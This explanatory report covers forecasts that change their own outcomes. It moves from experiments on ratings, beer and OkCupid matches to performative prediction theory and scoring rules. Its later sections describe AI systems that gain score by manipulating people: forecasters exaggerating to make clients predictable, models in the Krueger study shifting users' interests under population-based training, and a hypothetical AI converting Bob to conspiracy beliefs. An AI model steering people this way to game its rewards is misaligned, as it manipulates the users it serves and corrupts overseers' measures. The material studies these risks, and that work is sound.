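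The researchers calculated how closely each person's ratings followed the falsifications, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and negative numbers mean the ratings tended to move the other way. The average was 0.37, but individual figures ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of this spread must be noise, since there were only about thirty jokes per person. Still, the average effect of a forecast on people like Ana could hide some who adopt whatever an adviser tells them and others who barely respond.

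### Whether the enjoyment changed or only the rating

In the first experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, a forecast shown after the episode moved ratings almost as much as one shown before it, although the later forecast could not have changed what viewers felt while watching. High and low forecasts produced ratings 0.55 stars apart when shown afterwards and 0.70 stars apart when shown first. The researchers conclude that the forecast probably affects people while they are working out what rating to give. In King and Mertens's terms, the ratings would then be sensitive to the forecast in an interpretive way, and the forecast would not have changed how much viewers enjoyed the episode.

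In an earlier study, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction were highly consistent, but those shown a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original tended to shift towards it. They had all watched the films before the study began, so the prediction can only have affected how they remembered or reported the experience.

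The timing result is less decisive than it looks. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a star between early and late messages. People had also received the early message at least twenty minutes before giving their ratings, while the late one was still fresh in their minds. If the early message had less direct influence on the rating but also slightly changed how much people enjoyed the episode, the two messages could have had roughly equal effects on the ratings.

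Lee, Frederick and Ariely got the opposite result with beer (*Try it, you'll like it*, 2006). They offered pub patrons a regular beer and "MIT brew", regular beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned immediately after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

Williams reports that about 60% of the people who tasted blind preferred the beer with vinegar. Learning about the vinegar before tasting significantly reduced the beer's popularity, while learning about it afterwards did not. Lee, Frederick and Ariely conclude that the information changed the experience of drinking the beer, since people who had already drunk it did not revise their opinion much. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*, they had expected that telling people beforehand would put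 them off, but not that telling them afterwards would make so little difference.

Williams doubts that the experiment establishes this. The name "MIT brew" may have raised the hopes of people who did not know what was in it, particularly compared with an ordinary Budweiser, which many of them complained did not deserve to be called beer. People who knew about the vinegar would have had no such hopes, so the groups may have differed in more than when they learned about it. Drinkers who expected an unpleasant taste may also have swallowed quickly to avoid it. Knowing about the vinegar would then have changed how they drank, and therefore what they tasted, but not how the same mouthful tasted to them. This last objection matters less for Ana, because if a forecast led her to pay more attention to the good parts of her work, her experience would still have changed.

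Williams repeated the design at a free lemonade stand beside a cycle path in Massachusetts. Passers-by tasted two drinks described only as "samples of lemonade", one of which contained extra water. Among the 75 people who could choose between them, 50% of those told nothing about the water preferred the diluted lemonade, compared with 53.8% of those told before tasting and 60% of those told afterwards. None of the differences was statistically significant. The men's choices resembled the pattern in the beer experiment, but only five men were told afterwards.

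This was not a fair repetition of the beer experiment, as Williams partly acknowledges. Most people expect vinegar to spoil beer, but a runner who stops midway through an August run may be pleased to hear that a drink is watery. When a fact raises some people's expectations and lowers others', the average can stay the same even if everyone has responded. The experiment therefore casts little doubt on the claim that expectations can alter enjoyment, but it does show how hard it is to demonstrate this by varying the timing of a message.

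The beer and television results may differ partly because people gave their verdicts in different ways. Viewers had to turn a vague impression into a star rating, and could use the predicted rating on the screen as a guide. Drinkers only had to say which of two beers they preferred, so they had no rating to shift toward a suggested number. They also learned a fact about the drink, not a prediction of how they would judge it. Ana's situation resembles both experiments. "I am glad to be here" is as imprecise a verdict as a star rating, and the adviser gave her a prediction of it. But she heard the prediction before she began, and over the years it could affect what she noticed and how hard she worked.

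Researchers could adapt the timing test to a case like hers. They would tell some apprentices on the first day that an adviser had predicted they would love the work. They would tell others about this initial prediction only after five years, just before asking for their verdict. If the late announcement produced as many contented organ builders as the early one, the forecast would probably have changed what they said about their working lives more than the lives themselves. If only the early announcement had an effect, something that happened during those five years must have produced it.

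### Strangers who read that they were compatible

Expecting to like someone can change how they behave, because people respond to how they are treated, whereas a television episode stays the same whatever the viewer expects. This could have happened in an experiment by the dating site OkCupid, which its co-founder Christian Rudder described in a post on the company's blog, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). OkCupid calculates a "match percentage" for any two users as a measure of how compatible they are. Rudder reports that this number predicted well whether people would have a long conversation or exchange contact details. But users could see the number, so the company worried that it might work only "because we tell people it does".

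OkCupid therefore told pairs of users with an actual match of 30% that their match was 90%. It also told people who were good matches that they were bad ones. Other pairs saw accurate numbers, so there were four combinations of actual and displayed compatibility. The main outcome was whether two people exchanged four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation.

Conversations were most likely between people who were good matches and had been told so. Bad matches were also more likely to reach four messages when they believed they were good ones. Rudder adds that if a pair could have only real compatibility or a false claim of it, the claim "works just as well as the truth". On these figures, being compatible and being told so mattered about equally.

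This design is close to what is needed to answer Ana's question. It varies what the adviser says independently of what the adviser has calculated, so an existing fit cannot be mistaken for the effect of the announcement. But every group saw a number, so the experiment only compares an encouraging forecast with a discouraging one, and as the television experiment showed, much of such a difference may come from discouragement. Rudder's finding that announcement and fit were equally powerful also depends on how well the match percentage measures fit. If it captures only a small part of what makes two people suited, real compatibility could matter much more than the experiment suggests.

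The test has other weaknesses. Rudder's post is company publicity and gives no sample sizes for this test, so readers cannot judge how much of the pattern might be chance. The data on exchanges of contact details showed a similar pattern, but he says they were noisier. An exchange of four messages is also weak evidence of liking. Someone who trusts the site may persist with a dull conversation because she thinks a 90% match deserves a chance, even if she likes the other person no better.

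The same post also describes an app that OkCupid briefly ran to arrange blind dates. Rudder found that people who went on these dates had a good time more or less regardless of how attractive their partner was, even though they were as judgemental about looks as everybody else on the website. The number of messages people send online may therefore be a poor measure of how much they would come to like each other in person.

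Even so, the experiment allows for an influence that could not arise with jokes or beer. OkCupid showed the false percentage to both people in a pair, so each may have written more warmly and received warmer replies in return. A bad match could have turned into a pleasant conversation, giving both people a real reason to continue.

### From a joke to a way of life

All these experiments concern small matters, and people may handle large ones differently. Gendolla, Brinkmann and Scheder (2008), in *Ego involvement moderates the assimilation effect of affective expectations*, showed people neutral photographs and led some of them to expect something pleasant. They also varied *ego involvement*, roughly how much the task seemed to matter to a person's sense of self. People with positive expectations liked the photographs more, but only when their ego involvement was low.

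Ana's choice of craft matters a great deal to how she sees herself, so this result suggests that she would be harder to sway than someone looking at photographs. She would have more reason to examine the work carefully and to discount her expectations of it. But her involvement could also make her easier to sway. Unlike someone looking at a neutral photograph, she has a stake in liking the work, because after five years she has given up other careers for it and may want to believe that she chose well.

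*What You Expect is What You Get* makes the related point that, across the laboratory studies, participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear, and the results could not show whether assimilation or contrast predominates in real life. Both problems make it harder to apply the results to Ana. Nobody is hoping for a particular answer when she thinks over her five years in private, and her experience has been too rich and varied to resemble any one laboratory task.

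Some philosophers have drawn practical conclusions from this research. *The role of expectations in transformative experiences* (2022) accepts L. A. Paul's view that nobody can reliably predict what a transformative experience will be like, but argues that predictions still matter because experiences tend to assimilate to what people expect of them. A person facing such an experience would therefore have a reason to expect the best, and the adviser's encouragement would be useful to Ana even if the adviser had no evidence that she was suited to the work. The argument seems too hasty for an experience that lasts for years, because high hopes can also end in contrast.

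The largest difference is in timescale. The viewers, joke readers and drinkers gave their verdicts within minutes, and the researchers didn't check months or years later whether they still felt the same. OkCupid could have followed its users for longer, but it told them their correct match percentage once the experiment was over, so whatever happened to those couples afterwards was no longer the result of the false number alone. The Oak School experiment lasted longer, but it measured intelligence rather than liking.

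A small effect on a single evening could grow or shrink over five years. Adomavicius and colleagues leave to future research how far a recommender could shift people's preferences by repeatedly giving them biased predictions. Ana might consult her adviser every few months and hear each time that she will love the work. But she also gets new evidence every day about whether she does, and Jussim and Harber thought the effects of teachers' expectations were more likely to fade than to accumulate. The television experiments suggest an announcement effect well below 40 percentage points. They can't rule out one that large, however, because a forecast might make Ana a better organ builder, and watching television involves no comparable skill that a forecast could improve.

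## How a forecast can be accurate because it was announced

Developers who know that the adviser's forecast affects its clients could try to correct the forecast for that effect. But each correction changes the forecast, and so changes the effect. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason. He argued that a forecast published with enough authority would influence economic activity and so invalidate itself.

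Three scholars answered him in 1954, arguing that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for a public forecast's influence and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

### The response curve

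Suppose Ana's adviser gives her a percentage instead of telling her that she will love building organs. Her announced rate may depend on the percentage she hears. The *response curve* gives the announced rate for each forecast the adviser might make. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it equals the announced rate the curve gives for it. If 70% is self-consistent, then out of a hundred people like Ana who hear "70%" and enter the workshop, about seventy will be glad they did.

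*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the research, presents Simon's argument as a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A response curve shows the outcome that each announced forecast would produce. It starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal's lower end, and finishes on the right edge, at or below the diagonal's upper end. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at any such point is self-consistent. In one dimension this is the intermediate value theorem, and the general version uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

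The argument works only if the curve is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. A contrary client might be certain to dislike any path if the adviser forecasts at least a 50% chance that she will love it, and certain to love it otherwise. Her curve jumps over the diagonal, so any percentage the adviser announces will be wrong.

Economists have disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy of people trading under uncertainty and found that, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves. Ana's case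 is much simpler, with one probability and one listener. If her response has no sudden jumps, the 1954 argument guarantees that at least one forecast would be right for her, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how to find them.

### Drift towards the forecast

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a simple response curve called *drift*. In this report's terms:

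announced rate = *a* × forecast + (1 − *a*) × silent rate

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome towards what was forecast. At 0 the forecast has no influence, and at 1 every forecast comes true. Suppose *a* is 0.35, the slope measured in the joke experiment, and Ana's silent rate is 50%. If the adviser announces 90%, her probability of endorsing the path rises to 64%.

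On this curve, when *a* is below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is the silent rate, which is what would have happened without an announcement. If the adviser announces a number 40 points above the silent rate, the outcome rises by only 14 points and falls short of the forecast. If the adviser announces a number below the silent rate, the outcome ends up above the forecast.

Drift makes mistakes look smaller because the outcome moves part of the way toward the forecast. The visible error is (1 − *a*) times the real one. At *a* = 0.35, a forecast 1.5 points too high appears to be about 1 point too high, and the adviser's 40-point exaggeration to Ana appears to be 26 points. If *a* were 0.9, that exaggeration would appear to be only 4 points, which the developers might attribute to chance. They could recover the real error by dividing the visible one by (1 − *a*), but only if they knew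 *a*.

The formula assumes that announcing the silent rate has no effect. The second television experiment fits this assumption, but only for moderate forecasts, and it may fail for others. Chan's second curve, *reversion*, drops the assumption. The closer a forecast is to 0 or 100%, the more strongly it pulls the outcome towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. On Chan's formula, a client with a silent rate of 80% who hears "80%" has only a 69% chance of endorsing the path. The only self-consistent forecast for this client is about 73%, which already includes the disappointment or complacency it will cause.

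### A curve with three correct forecasts

No forecast above 50% can be right for Ana under drift. If the silent rate is 50% and a forecast of 90% is also correct, the curve must have a different shape.

Such a curve might arise because people often respond to a forecast with a yes-or-no decision. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), for example, describes schools where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. In the organ workshop, the master may save the interesting jobs for apprentices he expects to stay. Ana may stop trying once she hears that she will probably dislike the work.

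As an invented example, suppose she has a 20% chance of endorsing the path if the adviser forecasts a chance below 40%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 60% or higher. For forecasts between 40% and 60%, her chance rises in a straight line, by 3.5 percentage points for each extra point in the forecast.

| The adviser announces | Announced rate | Announcement effect | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
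| 20% | 20% | −30 points | none |
| 48% | 48% | −2 points | none |
| 50% (the silent rate) | 55% | +5 points | 5 points too low |
| 90% | 90% | +40 points | none |

Three of the forecasts in the table are correct if announced, but they lead to very different lives. If an adviser says 20%, four in five clients like Ana regret the workshop, and if it says 90%, nine in ten are glad of it. The adviser has a perfect record in both cases. The only forecast that is wrong when announced is the one that was accurate for Ana before the adviser spoke.

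The adviser therefore cannot use accuracy to choose which of the three forecasts to announce. Announcing any one of them would make it true and the other two false.

### Models trained on the results of their own forecasts

Machine learning researchers took up this problem much later. The field's standard methods assume that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* and founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is called performative because saying it performs the act of promising. The paper's examples include traffic forecasts that change the traffic and recommendations that shape preferences.

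Their main device is the *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from using that model. A response curve is a simple distribution map in which the model is a single number and the result is a single probability. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the model itself brings about. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting endorsement as 1 and its absence as 0.

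Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They use a model for a while, collect the outcomes, and replace it with a new model fitted to those outcomes. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, because no other would have done better on the data that resulted from its use. With squared error and one kind of client, each newly announced forecast is the share of the last group that endorsed the path, so the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones.

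| Round | Drift, starting at 90% | Threshold curve, starting at 45% | Threshold curve, starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 90% | 45% | 55% |
| After 1 retraining | 64% | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| After 2 | 54.9% | 20% | 90% |
| After 3 | 51.7% | 20% | 90% |
| After 4 | 50.6% | 20% | 90% |

Under drift, retraining brings the forecast to the silent rate from any starting point, because each round leaves only 35% of the previous error. On the threshold curve, a forecast that differs from 48% moves further away with each round of retraining until it reaches 20% or 90%, where it stays. A 48% forecast is self-consistent, but retraining would keep it there only if it were exactly 48%.

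Suppose the developers start by surveying a hundred people like Ana who entered the workshop without hearing a forecast. The true silent rate is 50%, and if the survey finds exactly that, retraining will take the adviser to 90%. But about three times in ten, chance will put the estimate below 48%, and then even very careful retraining will take the adviser to 20%. In that case, most later clients will regret their apprenticeships because of a small sampling error. A round of retraining would also take five years if the developers waited as long as Ana did before asking for a verdict.

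Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which retraining settles on a single stable model:

ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. The *strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises, for fixed data, as the model moves away from the best one. The *smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If two successive models differ by some amount, the resulting shift in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ times that amount. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this moves the best model by at most εβ/γ times the original difference. When this factor is below 1, successive models get closer together with every round.

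For the forecasts in the table, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1, and ε is the steepest slope of the response curve. Retraining therefore settles on the same forecast from any starting point if the curve is everywhere less steep than the diagonal. The drift curve meets this condition, with a steepest slope of 0.35. The threshold curve, at 3.5, does not, and although retraining still settles, the final forecast depends on the starting one. When the condition isn't met, retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example, with the same curve as the contrary client's, in which retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 100%.

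### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models, each judged on the data it would produce. Stability is defined by comparing models on one set of data, so a stable model isn't necessarily optimal.

An optimal model need not be self-consistent either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads shifts with the forecast. Their formula also applies to a client whose silent rate is 60% on a drift curve with *a* = 0.35. The stable forecast is 60%, with an average squared error of 0.240. The optimal forecast is about 72%. Only 64% of such clients would then endorse the path, so the forecast is 8 points too high, but its error is 0.236. Exaggerating lowers the error because it moves clients' chance of endorsing the path further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict.

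Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the loss is well behaved and the sensitivity is low, but the guarantee is loose. With squared error and a slope of 0.35, it allows a gap of 35 percentage points, and on the threshold curve it doesn't rule out a gap of any size.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a model can lower the performative risk. It can fit the present data better, which is ordinary *learning*, or it can make the data easier to fit, which they call *steering*. Suppose the adviser has been announcing 48% on the threshold curve, with an average squared error of about 0.25. If the developers tested a forecast of 90% on their existing clients, of whom 48% endorsed the path, the error would be 0.43 and they would reject the forecast. If they announced it to new clients, the error would fall to 0.09. The improvement comes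 entirely from steering, and nothing in the old data shows that it is possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data developers see there never challenges their beliefs.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work since 2020, explains why optimal models are harder to find than stable ones. Developers can check that a model is stable by using it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes it. To check that it is optimal, they would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce, which in general means exploring the whole distribution map. Ana's adviser would have to tell some clients that they will probably hate the work, to see how many then do.

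Lower performative risk is also a poor guide to what is good for clients. On Ana's threshold curve, 90% has a lower squared error than 20% (0.09 against 0.16), so the optimal forecast is also the encouraging one, but only because of these particular numbers. If both levels were ten points lower, so that 10% of discouraged clients and 80% of encouraged ones endorsed the path, the optimal forecast would be 10%. Squared error is lower when outcomes are more predictable, even if the predictable outcome is that most clients regret being in the workshop.

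### Forecasts that act on one person at a time

A distribution map can represent almost any reaction to a model, including changes in behaviour meant to get a better prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case that fits Ana better. In *outcome performativity*, the forecast a person receives can change her outcome, but not the characteristics the forecast was based on or the mix of people who receive forecasts. The paper's example is an American school system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate. The prediction may change whether a pupil graduates, since the school may help her, but it cannot change her past test scores.

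Each person's chance of the outcome then depends on her characteristics and on the forecast she gets, so each kind of person has a separate response curve. Ana's curve may have a threshold while another apprentice's is nearly flat, and an average of the two would describe neither.

The school example also shows why accuracy may be the wrong aim. If the system correctly identifies a pupil who is likely to drop out, and the school's help keeps her enrolled, the prediction will look wrong. Kim and Perdomo distinguish *forecasting* outcomes accurately from *steering* people towards good ones, and a developer who fixes one measure of success before training has already chosen between them. They propose learning a *performative omnipredictor*, a single model of how people respond to predictions, from which a decision-maker can derive the best forecast for any of several aims. They prove that such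 models exist and need not be as complicated as the process they model. Their learning method requires data in which people received randomly assigned predictions.

An omnipredictor for organ building would show the developers the three correct forecasts side by side, with the number of contented apprentices each would produce, but the developers would still have to decide what they wanted from the forecast.

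The narrower model leaves out some influences that matter for an adviser with many clients. If the adviser recommended organ building to thousands of people, there might not be enough workshops to employ them, and Ana's prospects would depend on what it told everyone else. The forecasts may also affect who enters the workshop, which changes the group whose verdicts the developers collect. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that in the basic framework, people react to each model as if it were the first. Real clients may have heard from friends how the adviser's earlier forecasts turned out.

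### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

The 1954 argument showed that correct public forecasts exist but gave no practical way to find them. Perdomo supplied one for the case where forecasts affect only outcomes. He aims for *calibration*, which means that about 70% of the clients told 70% endorse the path, and likewise for every other number. *Multicalibration* also requires this within many subgroups, such as clients with musical training. Perdomo proved that such forecasts can always be found efficiently, however abruptly people respond to them.

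The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One algorithm records past errors and gives more weight to those from similar clients and similar forecasts. Before each new forecast, it looks for a number at which these weighted errors cancel out. If there is none, it announces 100% when past forecasts near the top of the scale have been too low, and 0% when those near the bottom have been too high. Because this works against an opponent trying to make the forecasts wrong, it also works when outcomes follow a response curve. For each client, the finished adviser picks at random one of the rules it used along the way. Its calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of clients, so halving the error takes about four times as many clients.

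The random choice makes it possible to handle jumps in the curve. Perdomo considers a curve on which the outcome is always one percentage point above the forecast up to 50%, and one point below it after that, so no single forecast is self-consistent. But if the adviser announces 50% to half its clients and a fraction more to the rest, the first group does slightly better than predicted and the second slightly worse. The errors cancel, and the developers can make the gap between the two forecasts as small as they like.

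These forecasts are calibrated but nearly useless, because they give everyone a 50% chance. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible on this curve. A forecast of 0 or 100% would be wrong only one time in a hundred. Perdomo concludes that calibration is not enough and that a good predictor should use its power to steer outcomes. That may be reasonable for heart disease, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. On his own curve, however, forecasts of 0 and 100% have equally low average error, so minimising error gives no reason to prefer a population that loves its work to one that hates it.

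Calibration can also give a false impression of insight. On the threshold curve, an adviser could take a group of clients exactly like Ana and tell a randomly chosen half 20% and the rest 90%. Both forecasts would be correct. From its records, the adviser would appear able to distinguish people who were suited to organ building from people who were not, although the clients were all alike until it spoke. Checking the results within subgroups would not reveal this. Perdomo notes that someone looking only at a calibrated predictor's data might conclude that it has no influence on the outcomes: "It's just a great predictor."

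### The present state of the field

Much recent work tries to prove results about stability under weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) connects stability to no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies retraining when a model may change the mix of people it is applied to in any way that neither introduces a new kind of person nor eliminates an existing one. These results could matter for an adviser whose forecasts determine who enters a profession, but they concern whether retraining settles down, and on Ana's threshold curve it does so at 20%.

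Researchers agree less on what developers should do about a forecast's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two opposing views set out by Khosrowi. On the *appraisal* view, the influence can be good and developers may use it. On the *mitigation* view, developers should model how people respond and adjust the forecast to counteract the effect. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let developers' values undermine the model's credibility and mitigation may give up real benefits.

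On the threshold curve, the appraisal view would favour announcing 90%, assuming that it is good for clients to be glad of their work. A developer who took the mitigation view could look for the forecast that leaves Ana's chance of endorsing the path the same as if she had heard no forecast. That forecast is about 48.6%, and 50% of people like her would endorse the path after hearing it. Because it is wrong by 1.4 points, an adviser judged only on accuracy would have to replace it with one of the three accurate forecasts, all of which change her chance.

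## Why an adviser scored on accuracy may favour forecasts that change people

Accuracy alone gives the adviser no reason to prefer any of the three self-consistent forecasts on Ana's threshold curve. But developers' accuracy scores also depend on how predictable the outcomes are. If developers train or select an adviser for good scores, it may come to favour one of the three forecasts, and so one kind of life for Ana, without anyone intending to change what she wants.

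### What the score rewards

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast after the outcome occurs. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one it gets by announcing the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a worse expected score. A common example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared-error penalty from the retraining examples, so lower scores are better.

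If the adviser announces *r* and the client's chance of endorsing the path is *q*, then:

expected score = *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

On the right, (*r* − *q*)² is the forecast's squared error, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the client is, which is greatest when *q* is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast cannot affect the client, the adviser can reduce only the first term, and it does best by announcing *q*. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

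The assumption is false for Ana because her chance depends on the announcement. An adviser can therefore also improve its score by making her more predictable. At a self-consistent forecast, the error is zero and the score depends only on how unpredictable she is.

| Self-consistent forecast | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 48% | 0.48 × 0.52 | 0.25 |
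| 90% | 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.09 |

No other announcement on this curve scores better than 0.09, so an adviser scored this way does best by announcing 90%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the prediction in such a way that publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that probability correct. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it rates a forecast that makes a run likely as highly as one that makes a run unlikely.

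### Exaggeration on the drift curve

On the drift curve, *q* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*, where *s* is the silent rate and *a* is the strength of the forecast's pull. The expected score simplifies to *r*² + (1 − 2*r*)*q*. Substituting for *q* and setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives:

2*r* + *a* − 4*ar* − 2(1 − *a*)*s* = 0

and therefore, when *a* is below 0.5:

*r* = *s* + *a*(2*s* − 1) / (2 − 4*a*)

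If the formula gives a number below 0% or above 100%, the best announcement is 0% or 100%, respectively. Chan derived the same result with an extra term for the penalty of being caught misreporting.

This formula gives the 72% forecast for the client with a silent rate of 60% and *a* = 0.35, since 0.6 + (0.35 × 0.2) / 0.6 is about 0.72. The value 0.35 is only an illustration, because the effect of a predicted star rating on how people rate a joke is little evidence of how forecasts affect career preferences.

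| The adviser announces | Clients who endorse the path | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 72% | 64% | 0.230 | 0.006 | 0.236 |

Exaggerating slightly raises the adviser's expected score, because a small misstatement lowers the score only by the square of its size, while the gain from greater predictability is roughly proportional to its size. Chan shows that the same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the silent rate is exactly 50%. Auditing the forecaster and fining it for misreports reduces the exaggeration, but in Chan's model no fine eliminates it, because the expected fine for a very small misreport is also negligible.

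The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. With *a* = 0.35, a client with a silent rate of 40% would hear 28%, and her chance of loving the work would fall to 36%. Anyone with a silent rate above about 73% would hear that she was certain to love it. Ana's silent rate is 50%, so on this curve the adviser would have no reason to exaggerate to her.

The reward for exaggerating is also small. Developers would need to try each forecast on more than 12,000 clients before the difference between scores of 0.236 and 0.240 was twice its standard error. On the threshold curve, about a hundred clients per forecast would be enough to distinguish 90% from 20%. A steep response curve is therefore more worrying than a gentle one, because developers could reward the influence after seeing relatively few clients.

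Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response curve that has exactly one self-consistent forecast but gives some other forecast a better score. They also show that on smooth curves drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it claims certainty. Ana's threshold curve is an exception because it is flat around 90%, so a slight exaggeration there would not change her chance.

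For yes-or-no outcomes, special scoring rules can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. But such a rule must punish the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with straight-line response curves, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

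These theorems and simulations describe what a forecaster would announce if it knew how people would respond and picked the forecast that would score best. They don't show that a trained system would behave this way.

### Whether a trained system would pursue the reward

An adviser trained only on records of past clients may have no incentive to favour forecasts that change people. Training rewarded it for matching outcomes that had already happened, and its forecasts could not change them.

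Writers on AI safety discussed the problem after Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, named after an imaginary prediction machine, in October 2019. The LessWrong forum's topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists the parable with several follow-ups, including Nuño Sempere's 2020 collection of real cases. John Maxwell's reply, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, considers a machine with only a rough model of itself and suggests that a belief in extremely good predictors could lead it to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

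Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways the incentive could arise even if nobody trained a model on the effects of its forecasts. A model might learn to compare forecasts by their expected scores. It might learn only from historical data but behave differently once deployed, when its forecasts can influence outcomes. Or developers or the market might keep the models that score well and discard the rest. Hudson does not show that any of this has happened, but others have tested the last possibility in simulation.

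*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. It calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best immediate forecast was zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number stopped the other from varying in the next round, which made it easier to predict. A model could therefore improve its later accuracy by making a less accurate forecast first.

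Ordinary training almost never produced this trick. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. The trick often appeared in large groups of models trained this way, although the task and the score were the same. A second test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, gave similar results. In that test, a standard method called Q-learning also sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it chose the strategy that was supposed to be hidden from it 80 to 90% of the time.

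Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which articles users would click. They programmed the users to become more interested in topics the system showed them and to visit more or less often depending on whether they liked the top article. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a forecaster may need some skill before it can benefit from its influence.

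The users in this simulation were designed to be influenceable, so its results are not evidence of how much deployed recommenders change people. But the simulation partly answers the objection about past data by showing that the incentive can come from how developers choose between models rather than from how each model learns.

The adviser's developers could also give it an incentive to change people without thinking of what they do as training. Suppose they run several versions, retrain each on its own clients' verdicts, and regularly replace the version that has the worst Brier score with a copy of the best. On the threshold curve, retraining takes some versions to 20% and others to 90%. The developers will discard the ones at 20%, even though those forecasts are perfectly accurate. Retraining alone favours neither number, but comparing the versions on reactions they caused restores the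 incentive.

### When developers score the client's satisfaction

Developers may care more about pleasing clients than about accurate forecasts. A forecast of 90% for Ana serves both aims, but the aims would conflict if both levels of her curve were ten points lower. A forecast of 10% would then get the best Brier score, while 80% would get the best satisfaction score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about AI systems that maximise people's satisfaction and can also change what satisfies them. In the paper, a person's preferences are a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing the AI does and which the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He rates the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100.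 Over three or more rounds, the AI gets the highest total by converting him.

A general result has been proved for simple models in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run, every best strategy over a long enough period includes changing her. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a system that counts only today's clicks gains from misleading headlines, while one that also counts next month's clicks may lose from them because readers stop trusting it.

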